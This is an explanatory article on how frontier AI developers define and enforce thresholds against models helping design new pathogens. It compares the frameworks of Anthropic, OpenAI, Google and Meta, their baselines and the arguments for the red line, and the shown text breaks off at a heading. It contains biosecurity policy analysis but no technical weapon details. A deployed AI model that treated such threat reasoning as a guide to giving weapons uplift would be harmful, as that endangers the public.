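# Design of new pathogens as a red line for frontier AI, and how developers propose to hold back release

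## What a red line on pathogen design means

The companies that build the most capable AI models test whether the models can help people make biological weapons. They distinguish known threats, which are biological agents that authorities already recognise as dangerous, from novel threats, which somebody has newly designed or substantially altered. At the end of 2026, leading developers judge that their strongest models can give meaningful help with known threats but fall short of the capability level for novel ones.

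Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, labels these levels CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare expertise needed to make a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June, it had already called the verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Both assessments come from system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

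OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate biology tests for each, and the company rated both models in that release, Astra and Sol, High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio, an outside group, also tested Astra before its November release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with no distinct step change in biology over its predecessors.

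### Pathogens, general models and biological models

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease. Very few pathogens can cause a pandemic, which requires one that spreads easily from person to person in a population with little immunity to it. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, says in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* that AI tools could raise the maximum harm a malicious person can cause, because they might make it possible to design pathogens more dangerous than any found in nature. NTI calls the timeline uncertain but thinks designing such pathogens could be feasible within a few years if nobody builds sufficient guardrails.

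A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models available. The definition comes from an agreement between companies and governments at Seoul in 2024. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that an earlier version referred to "today's most advanced models", and that dropping "today's" lets the frontier advance as models improve. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when newer models surpass it, even if its own abilities haven't changed.

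General models learn mostly from text, images and computer code. A user can ask one to explain a paper, plan an experiment or work out why an experiment failed. Specialised biological models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences and usually output a sequence or a structure, which is of little use to a person who cannot judge it or work with it in a laboratory. But the specialised models have gone further in one respect at designing something new. Genome language models, which learn from whole genomes much as a chatbot learns from text, "have already generated novel viable organisms", according to a statement that leading AI scientists signed in London in April 2026. The statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice in Chinese and English from an institute of Tsinghua University. The signatories add that AI agents, models that carry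 out long tasks by themselves, can now help to build new specialised models, so the division between the two families is becoming a less useful guide to risk.

Most rules on frontier models cover only general models, and a red line with the same scope would not reduce the risk from specialised biological design tools. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), for instance, excludes these tools as narrow systems, though it allows that similar methods could suit them. techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, in which only 3% had any safeguards and 23% of the best-performing ones had high potential for misuse.

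### A red line, a capability threshold and a risk threshold

A red line marks a capability or use as unacceptable, so that reaching it should stop development or release until someone has contained the risk. One example is "No AI system should help anyone design a weapon of mass destruction". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law and arms control, where the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the claim that some risks must be prohibited rather than managed. Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in 2025, likewise defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", which rules out release even with better safeguards.

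The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful uses of AI by humans from red lines on harmful behaviour by AI systems acting on their own. Weapons don't fit neatly into either category, since a human has to want the weapon and a model has to be able to help. The Global Call lists them under behaviours, by which it means what AI systems can do. Its example for weapons would prohibit deploying a system that facilitates their development, while its example for self-replication covers both deploying and developing such a system. Under the weapons wording, a company could build a model able to design pathogens and keep it in-house without crossing the line.

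A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer writes down in advance as the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is "The model can meaningfully help a person with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon." The threshold describes only the model, and whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to cause it, what they can already do, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

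A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar limit, under which a system poses unacceptable risk if it has a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

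Pandemics make limits like the one in that sketch hard to write because the same limit can cover very different death tolls. A one-in-ten-million annual chance of exactly 1,000 deaths gives an expected 0.0001 deaths a year. The same chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people gives an expected one death a year, ten thousand times as many, yet both cases sit at the same limit. Regulators who set limits on fatalities therefore tend to use several pairs of probabilities and death tolls, and a sensible set would allow a lower probability as the possible death toll rises.

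AI companies mostly write capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds because they can test a model's abilities, whereas nobody can yet estimate the risk with much confidence. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then maps the ways a model could contribute to harm, and uses that map to work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too great. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. Setting the tolerable risk beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues concede that it also gives the company a motive to produce low risk estimates.

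Most capability thresholds in biology are based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with some stated baseline, such as internet search. If two people in ten complete a harmless laboratory task with search alone and five in ten complete it with a model, the uplift is three in ten. The same model would show less uplift against a stronger baseline. Companies usually refer to "meaningful" uplift without giving a figure, and Jackson and colleagues object that such phrases identify the right danger but are too vague to enforce consistently. Lawmakers have been more willing to use numbers, at least for the harm itself. Jackson and colleagues also note that California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

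### The if-then form of a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. The developer promises that if a model reaches a threshold, the company will put the corresponding safeguards in place before going further, or hold the model back if it cannot.

Developers start with a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. They derive a threshold from it and design tests to compare the model against that threshold. The tests must bring out the model's full capabilities, because a weak test could make a dangerous model appear to fall below the threshold. Developers generally test before release, and many also test during training and after release. A model below the threshold can be released with ordinary precautions, but if it reaches or exceeds the threshold,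 the developer must apply safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse. These include training the model to refuse, running classifiers (separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones), monitoring use, checking who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

Some companies' frameworks include no conditions for stopping a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

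Developers have also acted before test results were clear. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it explained how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. According to techUK's account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, all three major AI companies released models with heightened safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. None of these cases permanently stopped a release. In practice, the threshold for known threats has set conditions for release, and the frameworks treat the threshold for novel threats the same way.

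Those conditions can be severe. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries. It did so because much biological knowledge is dual-use (usable for good or harm) and because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A block that broad also keeps ordinary researchers from getting answers.

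### From the Biological Weapons Convention to the Global Call

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons. Whether work is lawful under the treaty depends on its purpose, so the same microbe can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapon. The treaty binds states, which must also prevent such work on their territory, but unlike the later treaty on chemical weapons, it has no body to verify compliance. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States intended to use AI to help uphold the ban, a plan that NTI welcomed. Unlike the treaty, a capability threshold applies to a company and depends on what a model can do, whatever the user's purpose.

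Scientists applied the treaty's logic to AI in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The series brings together senior researchers from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines, on self-replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Under the weapons red line, no AI system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. AI systems are not parties to treaties, so the last part presumably means that nobody should use one to do what the treaties forbid. The signatories also want developers to have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The research organisation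 FAR.AI reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day and received an enthusiastic response.

Two months later, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, made voluntary commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Each company can define its thresholds by abilities, estimates of risk or in some other way, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. At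 the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines aimed to turn such promises into international rules. Its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asks governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 and names engineered pandemics among the dangers. The campaign says it has more than 300 prominent signatories and has held talks with diplomats from over twenty countries. Its account of events up to mid-2026 lists workshops and growing convergence on which risks are unacceptable, but no agreement between governments.

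The term "red line" is still used mostly by campaigners and scientists. Companies write of thresholds, though some of their senior staff have signed the Global Call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The campaign treats company frameworks as red lines that are already partly in operation but need common definitions. That reading works as long as safeguards hold, because a model that reliably refuses to help design a pathogen gives nobody any uplift, whatever it could do without them. If someone steals the weights or gets past the protections, the model is over the scientists' line even though the company may have kept its promise.

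## How developers define the capability

Each company writes its own thresholds, so a model can exceed one developer's threshold but not another's. The wording also changes often. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for novel weapons twice since introducing it in March 2025.

### Anthropic: replacing a scarce expert

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, which match the labels CB-1 and CB-2.

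A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background.

Anthropic considers a model to have reached the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. The weapons must be able to cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". A model would meet this definition if it let a well-resourced team design and deploy a new agent from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a "small number of world-leading specialists". In footnotes, Anthropic explains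 that the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes, and that the specialists might number in the hundreds. The comparison could be with, for example, a world where people had only the best AI models of 2023.

Earlier versions defined the capability quite differently. Anthropic added the threshold in version 2.1 as CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, collected its members' definitions. According to its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), CBRN-4 covered a model that could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic's three examples of such uplift were designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, and dramatically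 lowering technical barriers.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0 replaced the state programmes with "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and added a scale of harm "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The heading still referred to novel weapons, but the definition did not mention novelty. Read literally, the definition covered a known agent that could cause harm on that scale but left out a new one that could do about as much harm as COVID-19.

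The current wording dates from version 3.3, in May 2026, and is unchanged in version 3.4. Anthropic (2026) explains the revision only briefly in its version history, as a change "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision lowered the harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, but raised the help required, from significantly helping a team to standing in for an expert the team lacks. Whether the new threshold is stricter therefore depends on the model. A model that replaced a missing specialist and let a team produce something as bad as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold, while one that significantly helped a team towards something far worse, without replacing any specialist, would have crossed only the old one.

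The threshold for known weapons has changed less, but it is now less detailed. Under version 2.1, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The current threshold contains no baseline, budget or time limit.

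### OpenAI: High, and two ways to reach Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the levels High and Critical for several kinds of risk. In general, a High capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new way of causing it, with "no ready precedent". By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

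OpenAI classes a model as High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what novices would get from unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", which OpenAI uses as its baseline. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so a biology student fits the definition better than a random member of the public.

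A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI defines "highly dangerous" as comparable to the agents in Class A, a category that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for the agents of greatest concern. It describes threats this severe as having high mortality and spreading easily, and says that giving more people the ability to create them could cause millions of deaths. The second way is to take a "regulated or novel biological threat" through the full engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention", once someone has connected the model to tools and equipment. Because this includes regulated threats, full automation is Critical even when the agent is already known.

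OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, repeats these definitions as Tier 2 and Tier 3 and adds examples. A Tier 2 model gives detailed advice, similar to a subject expert's, that lets a non-specialist troubleshoot successfully. A Tier 3 model might discover novel agents. Tier 1 includes models that provide minor uplift or lower barriers for experts. The document also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, matching the one in California's Senate Bill 53.

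OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Cybersecurity prompted the rewrite, which could also change the biology definitions.

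### Google, Meta and the industry consensus

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main threshold, the Critical Capability Level, as the point at which a model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. In April 2026 it added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google has no separate level for novel threats. In July it said that no model had reached the Critical Capability Level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

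Google's earlier definition described a more specific ability. As of May 2025, a model reached the level if it could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The present wording is closer to a risk threshold and is harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know the scenarios and Google's estimates of harm in each. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the new lower level but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment.

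Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from outcomes that the company wants to prevent. CB 1 is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. CB 2 is the spread to highly skilled people of high-impact weapons "with capabilities equivalent to known agents". CB 3 is the development by highly skilled people of biological weapons "with novel capabilities". (Meta's CB 1 and CB 2 are unrelated to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.)

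Meta then rates how much a model would contribute to any of these outcomes. The rating is High if releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to one. It is Critical if release could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned release. It is also Critical if continued development alone could contribute substantially to such a scenario. Whether the threat is known or novel therefore does not determine Meta's rating.

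The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' thresholds were slight variations on "non-expert uplift". A model provides this uplift if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum added that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

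| Developer and level | Who gets help | Baseline | Result | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | None stated | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with catastrophic potential | Not a condition |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a top specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Designing and deploying a novel weapon, with harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Not a condition |
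| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | Creating a known threat | Not a condition |
| OpenAI, Critical (expert condition) | An expert | None stated | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat | Not a condition |
| OpenAI, Critical (automation condition) | Nobody in particular | None stated | Completing the work on a regulated or novel biological threat | Full, with no human intervention |
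| Google, Tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Material risk of significant but not severe harm | Not a condition |
| Google, Critical | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | More expected harm, at severe scale | Not a condition |
| Meta, CB 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | No general-purpose AI | Known medium-impact weapons | Can affect the rating |
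| Meta, CB 2 | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | No general-purpose AI | High-impact weapons equivalent to known agents | Can affect the rating |
| Meta, CB 3 | Highly skilled groups with extensive resources | No general-purpose AI | Faster development of a novel agent with significant new capabilities | Can affect the rating |
| Frontier Model Forum, consensus | People with limited scientific expertise | Other available resources | Obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat | One possible sign |

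### Where a known threat becomes a novel one

Known and novel threats differ in what a would-be attacker lacks. Most people lack the skill to make a known threat, so a model that supplies it could help a large number of them. In 2025 Anthropic explained that its scenarios for known weapons involve large numbers of users with access to a model without safeguards. For a novel threat, the necessary knowledge does not yet exist, and very few people could produce it. The thresholds for novel threats therefore concern experts and well-funded teams, a much smaller group that could do something nobody has done before.

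The boundary between known and new agents is not always clear, because a person can also alter a known agent. Meta addresses this case most directly. If a skilled group makes a weaker agent as dangerous as an existing high-impact one, the result falls under CB 2, with the known threats, and under CB 3 only if it has "significant new capabilities". OpenAI's expert condition requires the threat to be novel and highly dangerous, but does not specify how much it must differ from existing agents. Under Anthropic's wording, an altered agent would count if making it took the rare expertise in question and it could do as much harm as COVID-19.

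Google avoids having to distinguish new agents from known ones by looking only at the amount of harm. This has some appeal, since a death from a known agent is as serious as a death from a new one. But Google's single level covers two quite different kinds of user, and it leaves out the people most able to design a new agent if those people are also well funded.

Companies also disagree about whether help with novel threats is worse than help with known ones. OpenAI places helping experts with novel threats one level above helping novices with known ones. According to definitions the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025, Microsoft put both at its top level, Critical. A model was Critical if it gave an expert meaningful uplift towards a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowered the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known one.

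### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline can change a company's assessment of a model. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices can complete a harmless laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25 with the best AI models of 2023, 40 with the models already on the market, and 45 with a new model. The new model's uplift is then 35 percentage points over the tools of 2021, 20 over the models of 2023, and 5 over the models already on the market. A company using the last comparison could conclude that the new model makes little difference, although more than four times as many novices succeed with it as with the tools of 2021.

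Some developers compare models against the tools available in a fixed year to avoid a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline creates a "shifting goalpost", where each model looks like a small step beyond the last while the absolute level of ability keeps rising. It also lets one company's release affect other companies' thresholds. Amazon's 2025 definition counts uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which would seem to include a rival's model once it is public. If one company released a dangerous model, the next company's model would then add less by comparison.

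The Forum thinks a fixed baseline year may prove too inflexible in the long run. Once every leading model far exceeds what people could do in 2021, all of them will be over the threshold, and the comparison will no longer separate a slightly better model from a much more dangerous one. The baseline also becomes difficult to test, because researchers have to keep the comparison group away from AI, and ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers.

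Google and Meta use a hypothetical world without certain kinds of AI as their baseline, rather than a particular year. Meta excludes only general-purpose AI, so its baseline would include specialised biological design tools, and anything those tools can do alone would not count as a capability added by a chatbot. Google excludes generative AI, a term that would also cover many of the specialised tools. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, which excludes any tool that appeared later. The differences between these three baselines will grow as the specialised tools improve.

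OpenAI's definition of Critical gives no baseline. The closest thing is its general rule for choosing which risks to track, which requires that the harm be impossible to cause without frontier AI, using only existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021"). Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends less on a year than on a comparison with a human specialist. It concerns a team that could not do the work without recruiting one, so an evaluator would need to know what such specialists contribute before judging whether a model can replace one.

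### Three test cases

Developers agree most about a model that could help a biology graduate make a known agent they could not make alone. The model would be High at OpenAI, and it would reach Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and Meta's CB 1 if the help was large enough. At Google it would reach one of the two levels, depending on the harm. The frameworks still differ on the end point. OpenAI's definition requires only that the novice can create the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it. A model that gave excellent laboratory advice but no useful help with later steps could therefore be High at OpenAI without clearly meeting Anthropic's wording.

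Suppose a team of specialists could develop a novel agent in four years unaided, and a model cuts this to two. The team already has all the expertise it needs, so the model doesn't replace any experts and falls below Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons. Under version 2.1, the model could have met the threshold if the team belonged to a state programme, because "substantially accelerating existing processes" was one of the listed examples. Anthropic has another threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams, and lists weapons development among the fields of concern, but it currently tests that threshold only in AI research.

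OpenAI would probably also place this model below Critical, since the experts could have done the work without it. A model that helps experts a great deal without being essential has no obvious place in OpenAI's tiers, because Tier 1 covers minor uplift to experts, Tier 2 concerns novices, and Tier 3 covers enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. Meta, by contrast, treats speed as a danger in itself. Its scenario for CB 3 is a group with extensive resources that can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a novel agent. Under Google's definition, a modestly funded team could count if faster work raised the expected harm enough, but a rich one would not.

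There are reasonable arguments for and against counting time savings toward the threshold. Halving the time a project takes lets a team make more attempts, and might allow a project to succeed that would otherwise have run out of money. But almost any model that is useful to biologists will speed up their work, and a threshold that counts every such gain would include models whose main effect is on medicine.

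The third example is a model that runs a laboratory by itself and makes a known agent for someone with little training. OpenAI's framework rates this model Critical, the level at which it calls for a halt to further development. At Anthropic, it would reach only the threshold for known weapons, because the agent is not new. If it could also design a novel agent, it would reach Anthropic's higher threshold too, since a system that does all the work clearly replaces the specialist. Google would consider the harm, regardless of how much of the work the model did. Meta includes "model autonomy" among the ways a model could contribute to a scenario before full release, which suggests a Critical rating. The Frontier Model Forum treats autonomous biological research as one of several indicators that a model may have reached the ordinary threshold for novices.

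OpenAI's automation condition is also narrow if read literally. A model would stay at High if a person still had to carry samples from one machine to another, a task almost anybody could do, because the model would not have completed the cycle "without human intervention".

### Thresholds without numbers

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members' thresholds are ambiguous. All the thresholds rely on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum says that developers must use their judgment to interpret them. This makes it harder to compare one company's verdict with another's. For example, if a model raises the share of novices who complete a task from 10% to 15%, two companies could disagree about whether the difference is meaningful while both following their own rules.

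*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the reviewers found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. They concluded that the frameworks are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. The scores are the reviewers' judgments of companies' written frameworks, which may differ from their practice, and the review predates Anthropic's current policy. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem for regulators. Laws now require companies to assess severe risks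 but mostly leave the method undefined, so regulators have to work with "qualitative descriptions and a variety of competing approaches".

Anthropic writes that AI is developing too quickly for it to be more exact, and that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and admits that they may disagree widely about what makes an argument good. It expects its recommendations to become more specific over time.

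Anthropic's own history provides some evidence for this position. Its first policy, from 2023, specified tests in advance and required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold. The company dropped both in October 2024. It said predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also reported that the tests in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer, because existing methods could not predict it with confidence. More recently, Anthropic put numbers into its threshold for automated AI research, including a doubling in the rate of AI progress. It has had to revise that threshold twice since February 2026 and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

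But this answers only part of the criticism. It explains why a company might not want to commit to specific tests, though the company could still say how large an effect would worry it. For instance, it could say that it would regard a doubling of novices' success on realistic laboratory work as meaningful, or publish the highest annual probability of a catastrophe that it would accept. Meta has done something like this in cybersecurity, where it rates a model moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each. For biology, Meta compares a model with levels of performance that it believes would remove an attacker's main obstacles, such as that of a domain expert. Numbers are harder to justify in biology because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a weapon, whereas a company can safely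 let a model attack a test network. Every figure for biology would therefore have to come from a proxy task.

OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This practice makes a vague threshold more cautious, as long as the company applies it consistently. OpenAI still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule something out, which it also describes as a "holistic judgment".

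## Why creating new pathogens is treated as off limits

Developers word their thresholds differently, but they and outside experts give much the same reasons for keeping this ability out of general circulation. The argument has five premises:

1. A pandemic can kill millions of people, it spreads beyond any target its maker had in mind, and nobody can recall it.
2. Scarce expertise is one of the main barriers to making a novel biological weapon.
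3. An AI model could supply that expertise to many people at once.
4. Defences such as screening lists, diagnostic tests and vaccines protect mainly against known agents.
5. Releasing a model is hard to undo, above all when the developer has published its weights.

The conclusion is that the ability to create new pathogens should not be widely available until the risk is contained. This is weaker than a permanent ban because it would let vetted scientists use the ability now and might let the public use it later. Critics mostly accept the first premise but dispute the second and third, which concern how much difference a model would make.

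### The scale of a pandemic

Almost all modern bioterrorist attacks used agents that do not spread from person to person. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) points out that those attacks harmed dozens of people at a time, whereas a newly designed virus could start a pandemic. Each infected person can infect others, so the death toll no longer depends on how much of the agent the attacker made. The attacker also cannot confine the disease to one country or stop it after a change of mind.

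These same features make a pandemic pathogen a poor weapon for most purposes. A government that released one would probably kill many of its own citizens, and few terrorist groups would gain from a disease that also killed their supporters. This is consistent with how rare biological attacks have been. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, counts fewer than a couple of dozen in history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The deadliest in modern US history, a series of contaminated letters in 2001, killed five people.

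But a pandemic can start without anyone wanting one. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that the scenario he worries about most is "an accidental release from a deliberate program". A state could develop a pathogen as a deterrent, with no plan to use it, and then lose control of it. (Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect new biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.)

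A small increase in risk also matters a lot when the possible harm is this large. Suppose, using invented figures, that an event killing 20 million people has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year, and that wide access to a model raises the chance to 0.6%. That increase of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, adds 20,000 expected deaths a year.

"Expected" here means an average over all the ways the year could go. In almost all of them nobody would die, and in a very rare one 20 million people would. Over ten years, the model would add about one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, so a company could easily go a decade without seeing any sign that its decision was bad.

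The result depends on figures that nobody has measured. If the true rise were a hundred times smaller, the expected toll would be 200 deaths a year, which the model's medical benefits might well outweigh. The example gives a reason not to dismiss a risk just because it is unlikely, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Expertise, skill and materials

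*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons have fallen sharply for nearly a century. Designing a new agent still takes knowledge that few people have. Batalis told Transformer that it is hard to say whether this lack of knowledge or something else stops people, because past attacks are so rare.

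Laboratory work is an obstacle to creating a new pathogen. An attacker needs equipment, materials and hands-on skill that a chatbot does not provide. In one trial, novices with a mid-2025 model did not do significantly better at laboratory tasks than novices with internet search. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Axios that AI "can't get around" the steps that require physical checking. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), a virologist who also works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, similarly argues that AI will not let people manufacture viruses without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

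One reply is that machines are taking over some laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise warns leading scientist*. But making a protein is much simpler than making a virus, and few people have a robotic laboratory.

A better reply is that good designs reduce laboratory work. Kaelber gives the example of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025, so the number a team could expect to test to find one success fell from a thousand to two. Kaelber infers that the team needed to produce a new virus will keep getting smaller. This reply is convincing for a small group of trained biologists, who can already do the tests, but it is much weaker evidence that a beginner could succeed.

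The premise can also hold when expertise is only one of several barriers. Suppose that one would-be attacker in 10 has the expertise and one in 100 can manage the laboratory work and materials. If the two are unrelated, one in 1,000 can do both. A model that supplied the expertise would raise this to one in 100, making the risk ten times as high even though most attackers would still fail.

States are a separate problem for the premise because they can already hire experts. This year's US intelligence assessment, quoted by Axios, says that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to produce and use traditional biological agents. Withholding a model would probably do little to hinder an established state programme. However, the assessment separately warns that advances in fields such as genome editing could lead to novel agents. Even a government might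 lack the right specialists to develop those.

### Help for many people at once

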